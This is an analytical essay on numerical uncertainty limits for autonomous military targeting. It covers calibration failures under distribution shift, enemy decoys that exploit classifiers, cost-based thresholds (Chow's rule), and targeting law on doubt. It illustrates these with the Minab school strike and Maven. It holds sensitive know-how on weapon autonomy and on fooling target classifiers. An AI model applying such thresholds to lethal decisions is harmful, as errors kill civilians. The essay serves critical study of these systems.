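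Other recent proposals accept the general idea but give no numbers. Annett and Giordano propose checkpoints at "defined escalation thresholds." A commentary from INSS, a research institute at the U.S. National Defense University, recommends shifting authority between people and machines as tempo, uncertainty and the risk of escalation change. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026) instead bases its rules for using lethal autonomous weapons on certification, authority, restriction and accountability.

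### Three uses of a limit

These proposals use limits on uncertainty for three purposes: testing a system before fielding it, switching between levels of autonomy case by case, and filtering the data that goes into a decision.

A test before fielding applies to the system as a whole. An army might refuse to buy a drone unless at least 98 per cent of its high-scoring detections were right in trials. Reed wants limits partly to avoid paying for weapons that the rules would never allow anyone to use. *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI* (Darling, Hesu and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring uncertainty as part of certifying machines that act in the physical world, and illustrates the approach with a system that detects drones.

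The test has to count how often a weapon mistakes other objects for targets, as well as how often it recognises real ones. Trumbull, in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), imagines a loitering munition that recognises 99 per cent of armoured vehicles but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. It would easily pass a test that counted only the armoured vehicles. If it flew over 10 armoured vehicles and 50 school buses, it would on average try to attack 9.9 armoured vehicles and 5 buses, so about a third of its attacks would be on buses. Trumbull proposes letting operators restrict where and when the weapon works, for example by flying it only at night and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools. The test result would then determine how the weapon could be used as well as whether it was bought.

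A switch works like selective prediction. In each case, the machine acts alone if its uncertainty is within the limit and otherwise refers the case. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) applies this rule to robots but uses the uncertainty figure only to rank cases, so a limit of 0.05 would not mean that the machine is wrong 5 per cent of the time. An officer would need test results to find its error rate. Reed's rule for updating the satellite catalogue is also a switch. Lowrance and colleagues designed a more complicated switch, a controller that changes the amount of checking instead of who authorises the attack.

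A filter applies to the data that a machine uses. Reed proposes that commanders set limits on the uncertainty of the inputs to each category of action. In her satellite example, the signals intelligence must itself be more than 75 per cent certain. Oktenli's August article for the Modern War Institute extends the idea to a list of conditions for each kind of action, such as working sensors, reliable navigation and recent data. A filter can catch mistakes that a switch misses. For example, a classifier might correctly label an object "rocket launcher, 0.99" while the drone's navigation is 300 metres out, so the missile could hit a house. The score would pass a limit of 0.95, but a limit on the uncertainty of the drone's position could stop the attack if the navigation system had detected the error.

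None of these proposals maps all three uses onto the loop levels. Table entries marked "inference" go beyond the proposals.

| Use of the limit | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before fielding | The system must pass before it may recommend targets (inference) | It must pass a stricter test before it may attack under supervision (inference) | It must pass the strictest test (inference), with limits on when and where it works (Trumbull) |
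| Switch, case by case | If a case misses the limit, the machine waits for a person (Reed, for the satellite catalogue; inference for attacks) | If a case meets the limit, the machine acts and a person can stop it (inference) | If a case meets the limit, the machine attacks; otherwise it does not (Sari, for the Harpy) |
| Filter on inputs | Poor data produces a warning or no recommendation (inference) | Poor data returns the decision to a person (Oktenli) | Poor data removes permission to attack, though the machine may still navigate or return (Oktenli) |

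Sari explains in *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that people choose the radar signatures the Harpy searches for and how closely a signal must match them. People therefore set the required certainty before launch, although they are out of the loop afterward. Sari points out that nobody can verify the particular target before launch because the weapon hasn't found it yet.

Sari describes three options for legal judgments that remain after launch. The weapon can return control to a person, make the judgment itself or break off the attack. Returning control requires a working communications link. Without one, a weapon that is not certain enough to meet the limit can only break off the attack or keep looking. An army that wants a person to decide doubtful cases must therefore keep someone within reach, even if most cases don't need them.

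### The shared argument

The authors give different reasons for their proposals, but the case for letting a number decide when a machine acts alone rests on four premises:

1. The machine's uncertainty estimates are reliable in the conditions where it will work.
2. People can decide how much uncertainty is tolerable for an action before the particular case arises.
3. Referring doubtful cases to a person leads to better decisions than letting the machine handle them.
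4. Someone answers for the number and for what the machine does within it.

If all four are true, an army can let the machine act alone when its uncertainty is within the limit and refer the other cases to a person.

Reed treats the first premise as a goal to reach through a common standard. Lowrance and colleagues expect classifiers to make mistakes on unfamiliar pictures but still use the classifiers' scores. A controller that receives a misleading score will set the wrong amount of checking, even if its designers wrote the rules carefully.

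The second premise has a precedent in how Western armies command people. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) describe mission command, in which leaders explain their intent, set a risk threshold and trust subordinates to make local decisions. They suggest treating autonomous machines similarly, though they doubt that all the principles of mission command apply to machines. A lieutenant can reinterpret an order in a situation it did not cover, but a numerical limit such as 0.95 stays fixed until someone changes it.

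The third premise explains why there is a middle band. Reed sends uncertain satellite matches to a person "to verify", and Lowrance and colleagues stop the process until an analyst has looked. Neither proposal measures how often the person gets the answer right.

The fourth is the least settled. Reed says at different points that the Department of Defense, senior leaders and commanders set the limits, but she wants responsibility to stay with commanders and operators at the "lowest possible echelon". A captain could then have to answer for an attack that met a limit chosen in Washington. Lowrance and colleagues let the commander turn the dial, but an engineer has already decided what counts as "high" confidence and what each rule requires. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) considers whether people could take responsibility for an autonomous weapon's later actions by authorising them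 beforehand in a kind of contract. With a dial, somebody else would have set some of the terms the commander was agreeing to.

The three uses of a limit don't all depend on the same premises. A switch that sends doubtful cases to a person needs all four. A test before fielding and a weapon like the Harpy, which doesn't attack without a match, don't need the third, because neither refers cases to anyone.

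## Whether the estimates stay reliable in war

The first premise is that a machine's uncertainty estimates are reliable in the conditions where it will be used. Testers can check this only with the cases they have, such as pictures from trials, exercises and past operations. A war may take place in another season or country, or involve vehicles that nobody had photographed. Engineers call such a difference between test conditions and conditions of use "distribution shift".

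Suppose that when a drone's classifier gave a detection a score of 0.95 in dry, open country, it was right 95 per cent of the time. The drone now flies over a town in snow and reports "rocket launcher, 0.95". The program calculated the score in the same way, but nobody has checked how often a score of 0.95 is right in snow. In the opinion essay *Military AI*, Oktenli argues that a score of 87 per cent, for example, is informative in the range of situations the system was tested in and means almost nothing outside it, even though the operator sees the same number in both cases.

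### How a good score goes wrong

A softmax score depends on how strongly a picture shows the features that separated the categories in training, not on how closely it resembles the training examples. In our earlier example, a picture of a launcher produced raw numbers of 4, 1 and 0 and a score of 0.94. Suppose the network had learned to tell launchers from lorries partly by the long tubes on their backs. A lorry carrying drainpipes that were longer and more numerous than any launcher's tubes might produce raw numbers of 8, 2 and 0. Its score for "rocket launcher" would then be 0.997, higher than the real launcher's, although no training picture had shown such a load.

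Scores can also mislead when every picture is familiar, because the mix of objects has changed. Suppose that testers used equal numbers of launchers and lorries, and that the scores were perfectly calibrated. A score of 0.95 then means odds of 19 to 1 that the object is a launcher. If launchers and lorries look the same in the field as in the test, the odds there are:

odds in the field = odds in the test × (launchers per lorry in the field ÷ launchers per lorry in the test)

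If one vehicle in ten is a launcher, the odds that a detection scoring 0.95 is right are 19 × 1/9, or about 2.1 to 1, which is a 68 per cent chance. If one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, the odds are 19 × 1/99 and the chance is 16 per cent, so about five in six of these detections would be lorries. Engineers can correct the scores if they know the new mix, but an army is usually still trying to find out how many launchers are in an area.

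The guarantees of conformal prediction can fail in the same way. The program whose sets of labels were always right in open country and always wrong in towns met its 95 per cent target because only 5 per cent of the test pictures showed towns. If half the pictures in the war show towns, its success rate drops to 50 per cent. The general limit on the damage is:

success rate in the field ≥ success rate in testing − total variation distance

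The total variation distance is the most that the probability of any one event differs between testing and the field. Here the share of towns rises from 5 to 50 per cent, so the distance is 0.45. The formula's lower limit is therefore 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50, and the program performs exactly at that limit. An army can use this limit only if it can estimate the distance, which requires data from the war.

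### What researchers have measured

The main early comparison is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019). It included networks trained on ordinary photographs and tested on copies spoiled by effects such as fog, blur and noise, at five levels of severity. The networks made more mistakes as the pictures got worse, but their confidence scores did not fall enough to match. Temperature scaling, the usual way to recalibrate a network, worked well on clean pictures but much less well on badly spoiled ones. Averaging the scores of several separately trained networks was generally the most reliable method as the pictures got worse, though its calibration deteriorated too.

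*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of tests in which the data change between training and use, includes a closer counterpart to military reconnaissance. A network learns to recognise types of buildings and land use from satellite images, then classifies images from later years. A standard network was right about 53 per cent of the time overall, but only about 32 per cent in Africa, where training images were scarce. These figures measure accuracy, not calibration, but they show that overall performance can be much better than performance in the region where a war is fought.

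Language models have a similar problem. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues trained models to estimate the chance that they could answer a question correctly. The models could partly do this for new kinds of question, but their estimates were less well calibrated. A model's good result on multiple-choice questions, such as those in ConfidenceBench, is therefore weak evidence that its confidence in a summary of intercepted radio traffic is reliable.

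All three studies used models that are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that alone doesn't make their confidence scores accurate. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time in a new setting but its confidence scores are still 0.99, it makes ten times as many errors as the scores imply.

The best-known accuracy figures for a military system are for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began by using software to search drone video. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) repeats figures that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven was right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather.

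These figures are more than two years old, and the software has changed a great deal since then, so they are a poor guide to its accuracy today. They still illustrate how much the weather alone can affect accuracy. They can't be used to determine whether a limit on uncertainty would have worked, because they don't include Maven's scores. If its average score had fallen from 0.60 to 0.30 along with its accuracy, a limit would have referred more cases to people in bad weather. If the average score had stayed at 0.60, Maven would have been right only half as often as the score implied, and a limit would have let many of the errors through.

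### An enemy who chooses the cases

Unlike snow, an enemy can adapt to how a classifier works. Armies hide vehicles under nets, paint them, build decoys and jam sensors, and they repeat whatever works. A Ukrainian drone developer quoted by Livingstone warns that camouflage can defeat automatic targeting.

The mathematical guarantees assume that new cases are drawn at random from the same population as the test cases. An enemy who knows a classifier's weakness can change that population. Suppose that in trials, 1,000 detections of launchers passed the uncertainty limit and 10 were wrong, an error rate of 1 per cent. All 10 were lorries with the same unusual load, which the classifier mistook for launchers. The enemy then sends out 200 such lorries alongside 100 launchers. If the classifier accepts all 300 as launchers, two-thirds of its detections are wrong, although the program hasn't changed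 since the trials.

Raising the limit may not help. A decoy builder can copy a clean launcher from a catalogue, while the real launcher is muddy and half covered by a net. If the decoy scores 0.98 and the launcher 0.91, a system with a limit of 0.95 can attack the decoy but must refer the launcher to a person. A missile fired at an inflatable decoy wastes only money and time, but the same weakness could lead to an attack on a civilian lorry that resembles one of the enemy's disguises.

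Testers should add decoys and camouflage to their trials, so that they learn how well the program copes with those tricks. Reed accepts that some cases will always be unobserved, and recommends improving the coverage of training data by sampling more randomly instead of just collecting more of it. Random sampling covers variations in weather, terrain and lighting well, but it is much less useful against an enemy, who doesn't choose disguises at random.

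### Errors that no score can show

A score can be accurate and still lead to an attack on the wrong people. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from the October 2019 U.S. raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The U.S. military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he was telling the truth, the attack hit farm labourers even though Maven had correctly detected a vehicle. Even a score of 0.99 for "vehicle" would not have indicated who was inside.

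In the most serious recent case, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Other counts are higher; Defense One (2026) reported 175 dead.

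The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late October. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to delay it until after the November elections. Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from journalists and their unnamed sources, who broadly agree that the military's records were out of date.

The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound. Satellite images show that it had its own entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that the target coordinates came from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, which still labelled the building as part of the military site. Just Security adds that officers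 reportedly used the data without checking them against current images, which showed the building's civilian use.

AI's role in the strike is less certain. In the weeks after it, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quoted sources who blamed people, and Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* called AI's role unclear. Later reports gave software a larger role. According to Bloomberg's sources, as summarised by EconoTimes, the Maven Smart System, a descendant of Project Maven that combines many kinds of data, recommended the mislabelled site among its targets for the first day, and some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Pentagon investigators listed reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the causes, along with old intelligence and old images.

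These accounts are compatible, since software can pass on a mistake that people made. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. Some early coverage focused on Claude, Anthropic's language model, which is one component of the Maven Smart System. According to The New York Times, Claude doesn't create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. There is good evidence so far that the record was outdated. The claim about Maven's recommendation comes from unnamed sources, and nobody has shown that the strike would not have happened without AI.

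Whatever the software did, the case shows a limit of confidence scores. A program could have compared the database with a satellite image and correctly reported, with a score of 0.99, that this was the building in the record. But the record itself wrongly listed the building as military.

Even careful calibration might not reveal such an error. To calibrate a program, testers compare its outputs with the truth, but for buildings in a hostile country they may have to rely on the same database for the truth. If the database lists a school as a barracks and the program outputs "barracks", the testers count the answer as correct. Even a thousand such tests would show only that the program agrees with the database, whose entries may be out of date.

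### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

One response is to add a check for inputs that differ from the training data. The program measures its epistemic uncertainty, for example by how much several networks disagree about a picture, and refers the picture to a person if the uncertainty is too high. It uses the confidence score only for pictures that pass this check.

Engineers can choose how often the alarm goes off for familiar pictures. Suppose they accept 5 per cent, and the alarm catches 80 per cent of unfamiliar pictures. Suppose also that 900 of 1,000 detections involve familiar pictures and 100 involve unfamiliar ones. People would then have 125 cases to check, 45 familiar and 80 unfamiliar, and the other 20 unfamiliar cases would go through with scores that nobody has tested.

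The 80 per cent figure is much less reliable than the 5 per cent figure. Engineers can measure the false alarms with pictures they already have, but the share of unfamiliar pictures the alarm catches depends on what those pictures show. Engineers can test the alarm with snow, smoke, a dirty lens or a foreign lorry, but not with a vehicle that nobody on their side has seen.

An alarm of this kind works well for snow, partly for new equipment, and poorly for a good decoy, which is built to look familiar. It also misses a change in the mix of launchers and lorries, because each picture still looks like the ones in training. A program could compare a day's detections with the test data and find that far fewer of them were launchers, but that would not show which detections were wrong. At Minab, the alarm would have had little to detect if the program's input showed only an ordinary building and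 an ordinary database entry.

### Recalibrating in the field

An army can also collect new cases during the war, check them and adjust the scores. This directly addresses changes in weather or in the mix of vehicles, if somebody can establish the correct answer for each case.

One obstacle is the number of detections that testers must check. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of the detections above a limit are right, they need to check 59 without finding a mistake. If they find one mistake, they need 93 in total. A unit that can check ten detections a day would need about six days even if it found no mistakes, and snow may melt or the enemy may change its camouflage before then.

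The checked cases are also unlikely to be typical. Staff learn most about the objects they attack, because they look at the results. They learn less about the ones the machine rejected, and usually nothing about the ones it missed. Even after an attack, staff may not be able to tell whether a burnt wreck was a launcher or a decoy. If they record decoys as launchers, recalibration will raise scores that should fall.

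If a program's scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones in new conditions, recalibration does little to fix this, as Rabanser and Papernot found for common methods. A recalibrated program might give accurate scores of 0.60 in snow, but then almost every case would go to a person. That is safer than a false score of 0.95, though it removes most of the benefit of using the machine.

### Keeping to tested conditions

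The simplest reply is to let the machine act alone only in conditions like those of its tests. Oktenli proposes that every score should come with the range of situations in which it is valid and whether the present case falls within that range. Outside it, the machine would automatically lose authority, as in his other proposals. He argues that an army could write this into a contract and audit it, whereas operators cannot act on an instruction to trust the machine "appropriately".

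This works well for conditions that can be measured without relying on the classifier, such as altitude, light, snow, the type of camera or the age of a satellite image. For example, if an army had known that Maven's accuracy fell by half in bad weather, it could have required closer checks in that weather. The drawback is that the machine helps less in those conditions, and an enemy who knows the rule can choose to move when it snows.

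The rule's reliability depends on how complete the list of conditions is. A drone tested over snowy towns in daylight may be within the tested range on every item and still fail because local farmers carry drainpipes, which it mistakes for weapons. The list also cannot include "no new deception", because no instrument measures that.

### Recording where the doubt comes from

The last reply is Reed's point that separate uncertainty figures show where doubt enters, even when the combined figure is too large to use. In her example of a drone watching a possible target, she asks how certain anyone is that the operator received "sound baseline intelligence" on where to point the camera. A similar question needed an answer at Minab.

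If every record had shown the date when someone last checked it, an entry about ten years old would have stood out, whatever score the software gave the building. Dating the records is the only one of the four replies that addresses errors in the input data. Someone would still have to estimate how quickly such records go out of date, and Reed acknowledges that quantifying a model's basic assumptions remains a problem.

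Recording doubt also doesn't make anyone act on it. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If they are right, a form of Reed's proposal was already in place for this kind of error. A stronger version would prevent the system from proposing a building as a target until someone had compared the building's record with recent images. Commanders in a hurry might still waive the rule, but they would have to do so openly.

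Since the strike, the military has made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. The system can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. It cannot correct the official databases by itself, so an error may remain there for the next user.

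The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts also want automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps. The school at Minab had its own website, so such a comparison might well have caught the mistake. It would add information that the military database lacked, which no adjustment to a confidence score can do. An enemy could label a barracks as a school on a public map, so a mismatch would be a reason for a person to investigate, not proof that the building is civilian.

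## How high the required certainty should be

Even if a drone's scores are well calibrated, someone has to decide how high a score must be before the drone may act without asking a person. The second premise is that people can set this threshold before a particular case arises, so they need some way of choosing it.

### A limit based on costs

The standard method for setting the required certainty is Chow's rule, named after an engineer who studied machines that read printed characters. When a machine's reading of a letter is uncertain, the machine can accept the most likely reading, which risks a mistake, or leave the letter to a clerk, which takes time. The rule picks the option with the lower expected loss.

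Let *p* be the chance that the machine is right, *W* the cost of a wrong action and *R* the cost of a referral. If a right action costs nothing, acting alone costs (1 − *p*) × *W* on average. The machine should act alone only if that is less than *R*, which means:

*p* > 1 − *R* ÷ *W*

Suppose a referral carries a loss of 5 and a wrong action a loss of 100. If *p* is the probability that the action is right, the minimum *p* for acting alone is 1 − 5/100 = 0.95. When *p* is 0.97, acting alone has an expected loss of 3, so the machine should act. When *p* is 0.90, the expected loss is 10, so it should refer the case.

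The machine has to determine only which side of the limit *p* is on, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a limit of 0.80, where it makes no difference whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96. But if detections that score 0.96 are right only 88 per cent of the time, acting on them costs 12 on average, more than twice the cost of referring them. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) adds that people usually don't know the costs either.

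The penalty for a referral, *R*, can also change from case to case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of the rule that allows for this. If the launcher may fire at any moment, waiting for an analyst might raise *R* from 5 to 20, and the limit falls to 0.80. This assumes the delay is equally harmful whatever the object is. If the extra 15 applies only when the object is a launcher, the limit is about 0.83.

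The calculation so far assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. Suppose instead that they get 2 per cent of referred cases wrong, and that their mistakes also cost 100. A referral then costs 5 + 0.02 × 100 = 7, and the limit falls from 0.95 to 0.93. If they get 10 per cent wrong, it falls to 0.85, so the rule gives the machine more freedom when an army's reviewers are less accurate.

### What a limit implies

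We can also use the formula to work out how bad a wrong action would have to be to justify a given limit.

| Limit | A wrong action is as bad as | Errors in 1,000 actions at exactly this certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 referrals | 200 |
| 0.95 | 20 referrals | 50 |
| 0.99 | 100 referrals | 10 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 referrals | 1 |

If a referral takes five minutes of an analyst's time, a required certainty of 0.95 implies that a wrong action is as bad as losing 100 minutes. That may be reasonable for Reed's satellite catalogue, where someone can correct a wrong entry, but it is absurd when the wrong action is killing a lorry driver.

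An army might decide that a wrongful killing is as bad as 100,000 such referrals. The limit would then be 0.99999. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the weapon met it, testers would have to check about 300,000 detections without finding a mistake. No army is likely to manage that, so in practice a person would have to approve every attack of this kind.

The calculation changes when there is no time to ask. If a missile will hit a ship in a few seconds, referring the case amounts to not firing. Let *L* be the loss if the ship's gun fails to fire at a real missile. Firing is then cheaper on average if (1 − *p*) × *W* < *p* × *L*, which means:

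*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *L*)

If a wrong shot would bring down an airliner with 200 people on board and the missile would kill 200 sailors, the limit is 0.5. If the aircraft carries only 20 people, the limit falls to 20/220, or about 0.09. The gun would then fire at an object that is ten times as likely to be a passenger plane as a missile. Many people would reject that result even if they accepted all the numbers used to calculate it.

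### Errors at scale

If a machine takes 1,000 automatic actions, each with a 95 per cent chance of being right, about 50 will be wrong. If the errors are independent, the total will usually be between 36 and 64. If they share a cause, such as a good decoy, the total could be far higher on some days and lower on others. Detections that pass a limit of 95 per cent will mostly score above it, so the expected number of errors depends on their average score. With an average of 98 per cent, there would be about 20 errors.

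Lowrance and colleagues expect thousands of targets a day in a large war, so the 50 errors could all happen in one morning. Chow's rule gives the same limit however many cases there are, because it adds up the losses from each case. That makes sense only if the fiftieth mistake is no worse than the first. An army that could accept one wrong strike a day, but not 50, would need a limit of about 0.999 for 1,000 daily actions.

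The arithmetic also shows why people argue fiercely about the figures for Lavender, a system Israel's army used in Gaza to help identify suspected fighters. *+972 Magazine* reported on it in 2024, and the army called the magazine's figures "baseless in fact". Jefferies's article for The Cove leaves open whether the list had 37,000 names or 3,700, and whether the error rate was 10 per cent or 1 per cent. Depending on the combination, between 37 and 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. These are not estimates of deaths, because a person could be on the list without being attacked.

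### What the law requires in case of doubt

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty with 174 parties, has three rules on uncertainty about targets. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires them to treat that person as one. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for objects that normally have a civilian use, such as houses and schools. The United States has not joined the treaty, and the Pentagon's law of war manual rejected any such presumption until a revision in July 2023.

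None of these articles specifies how much doubt is too much. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, looked for an answer in the records of the conference that drafted the treaty. Belgium and the United Kingdom proposed an amendment under which the presumption would last until there were reasonable grounds to think that the person was about to commit a hostile act. The delegates rejected this amendment and an Australian one without settling the level of doubt. Schmitt and Schauss conclude that the law can't require complete certainty, since states have always attacked some targets despite doubt.

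Governments have filled the gap in different ways. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) compares several national manuals. *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, a Just Security essay by the law professor Adil Haque, adds the Dutch approach. The last column of this table is inferred, because none of these countries gives a number.

| Country | How sure an attacker must be | Rough equivalent |
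|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Any uncertainty counts in the person's favour | Close to 1 |
| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" | Well above 0.5 |
| United Kingdom | No "substantial doubt" | Unclear |
| Norway | More likely than not | Just above 0.5 |
| United States | An honest belief in good faith, based on more than speculation | None |

When France and the United Kingdom joined the treaty, they declared that the rule of doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect troops.

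International experts have mostly left the required level of certainty to judgment. The test in a manual on air and missile warfare is whether the doubt would make a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances hold back. The reasonable-commander test in Jefferies's scenario is a version of this. Under ICRC guidance from 2009, which Schmitt and Schauss quote, an attacker should consider the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a mistake would do to the attacker's forces or to civilians. Chow's rule has similar inputs, since urgency raises the penalty for a referral and harm to civilians raises the penalty for a wrong action.

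American forces have used two stricter-sounding phrases, "reasonable certainty" and "near certainty", neither of which has an official percentage. In Afghanistan and Iraq, their rules required "positive identification" of a target, defined as reasonable certainty that it was a legitimate military target. A 2013 White House policy on counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields required near certainty about the target and near certainty that no non-combatants would be hurt. Schmitt and Schauss treat both standards as policy choices, which can demand more than the law does.

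The legal standards set how sure anyone must be before attacking, while Chow's rule sets how sure a machine must be before acting without a person. A machine's limit should therefore never be lower than the legal minimum. Even if delay were so harmful that Chow's rule gave a limit of 0.40, Norway's standard would forbid an attack at that certainty, because the target would more likely be civilian than military.

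### The dispute over numbers

Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, sees little difficulty in quantifying doubt. An armed force would choose a certainty threshold, such as 80 per cent, and treat anything lower as doubt. The threshold could vary with the situation, the target and the likely harm to civilians, but in Vestner's view it should never fall below 50 per cent.

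Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor whose work Schmitt and Schauss discuss, ranks the required levels of certainty without giving percentages. He borrows from American constitutional law on searches, where the police need stronger evidence for a greater intrusion. "Reasonable suspicion" would be enough to attack ordinary military equipment. Attacking an object that normally has a civilian use would require "probable cause", and attacking a civilian who seems to be taking part in the fighting would require a "preponderance" of the evidence. Corn reserves the highest level, similar to "clear and convincing" proof, for unconventional targets away from active fighting.

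Schmitt and Schauss write their own approach as a formula but refuse to put numbers into it. An attack is lawful, as far as identification is concerned, if:

value of the desired effect × chance of achieving it > weight of the unintended harm × chance of causing it

The chance of achieving the effect depends on the chance that the target is what the attacker thinks it is, the chance that the weapon destroys it, and the chance that destroying it produces the effect. Suppose the person in a building is an insurgent leader with a probability of 0.8, a strike would kill whoever is inside with a probability of 0.9, and the leader's death would disrupt the group with a probability of 0.5. The chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36, and the chance of killing the wrong person is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The expected benefit of the attack therefore exceeds the expected harm if the disruption is worth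 more than half as much as the harm of killing the wrong person.

If the weapon always works and destroying the target always has the desired effect, this becomes the formula for the ship. With a harm of 100 and a benefit of 900, the limit is 100/1,000, or 0.10. Schmitt and Schauss would object to that calculation, because they think nobody can express the value of an attack mathematically. They also accept that a target's status can't rest on speculation. But they hold that a more valuable target justifies more uncertainty, and the formula allows the limit to fall below one half.

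Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, had already attacked this kind of balancing. He argues that it would let soldiers intentionally kill people who are probably, or even almost certainly, civilians. Under his alternative, soldiers must at minimum reasonably believe that a person is a combatant before they attack. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises steeply with the harm a mistake would do, because Haque considers killing an innocent person worse than failing to stop someone else from killing one.

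Schmitt and Schauss illustrate his levels with three armed men. If the men pose no immediate threat, a soldier must be "reasonably convinced" that they are insurgents. If they seem about to attack a similar number of soldiers or civilians, the soldier need only be "reasonably confident". "Reasonable belief" is enough only if they seem about to attack a much larger group. Schmitt and Schauss reject this scheme because it brings moral philosophy into the law. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) accepts a minimum level of certainty but would define it as a preponderance of the evidence, partly because rules about what soldiers believe are hard to apply. That definition is easier to turn into a number, since lawyers usually take it to mean anything above 50 per cent.

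Sari calls the search for a fixed threshold misconceived, because the required certainty depends on the military advantage and the risk posed by a mistake. This is a good argument against using one number for every attack, but a much weaker one against a table of numbers or a formula like Chow's that gives a different limit for each case. Whether anyone can put numbers on the advantage and the harm remains in dispute.

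### The strike on the Razzo family

A probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Haque requires enough reliable evidence to justify forming any belief at all. A strike in Iraq illustrates the difference between a probability and the amount of evidence behind it.

In September 2015, aircraft of the American-led coalition destroyed two homes in Mosul and killed four members of the Razzo family. Drones had watched the site for 95 minutes over three days. They recorded unarmed men opening a gate for cars, but no women or children. The coalition concluded in its report that the footage fitted its description of an Islamic State site. Haque replies in an essay for Just Security that the footage fitted a family home equally well.

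Evidence that is equally likely under both explanations does not change the odds. If analysts had thought there was a 60 per cent chance that the site was military, they should still have thought so after watching the men at the gate. Instead, the coalition's report presents the footage as a reason for confidence.

Haque also finds nothing in the report to suggest that more surveillance was impossible. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, so reaching a limit doesn't end the duty to check. If a drone's score for "rocket launcher" is 0.96, the limit is 0.95 and another pass over the object is feasible, the attacker still has to make that pass. Chow's rule leaves out the option of checking again, because it compares only acting and referring.

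### Certainty and proportionality

Suppose the launcher is parked under a block of flats. The drone may identify it as a launcher with 99 per cent certainty, but that does not affect whether the attack would kill too many of the people upstairs. Sari points out that the proportionality rule applies only to attacks on military objectives, so verifying the target has to come first. A limit on uncertainty about the target's identity can, at most, complete that verification.

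Setting a second limit, for proportionality, would be harder. Vestner describes computer tools that already handle part of the assessment by estimating how many civilians an attack would kill or injure. If there is a 10 per cent chance that 30 people are at home and would die, the expected number of deaths is 3. But that figure doesn't distinguish a small chance of many deaths from the certain death of three people. It also doesn't show whether three deaths are excessive, which depends on what the launcher would do if it were not attacked.

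Some delegates at the treaty conference complained that the proportionality rule compared things that had no common measure. Vestner reports that this view is still very common among lawyers. He nevertheless expects that armies using AI will have to quantify "excessive" in some way, and notes that researchers have already built a computational model of the comparison. Someone would have to enter the value of a civilian life into such a model, which would make that judgment explicit but no easier.

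An army can avoid most of the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage by letting the machine act alone only where it is almost certain that no civilians will be hurt. The US "near certainty" policy of 2013 took this approach for strikes that people ordered. The ICRC similarly wants to confine autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. This works better at sea or in an empty desert than in a town. It also depends on judging whether civilians are present, which machines can get badly wrong because their sensors may miss people.

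### Soldiers and civilians on one scale

Chow's rule requires the harm from waiting and the harm from a wrong attack to be measured in the same units, even though waiting may endanger the attacker's own soldiers while a wrong attack kills civilians. Suppose that waiting for a reviewer leads to an average of 0.1 deaths among those soldiers and that a wrong attack kills two civilians. If all lives count equally, the required certainty is 1 − 0.1/2 = 0.95. If a soldier's life counts four times as much as a civilian's, it is 0.80, and if a civilian's counts four times as much, it is about 0.99. Only the relative value placed on the lives differs between these calculations, so testing cannot show which level of certainty is right.

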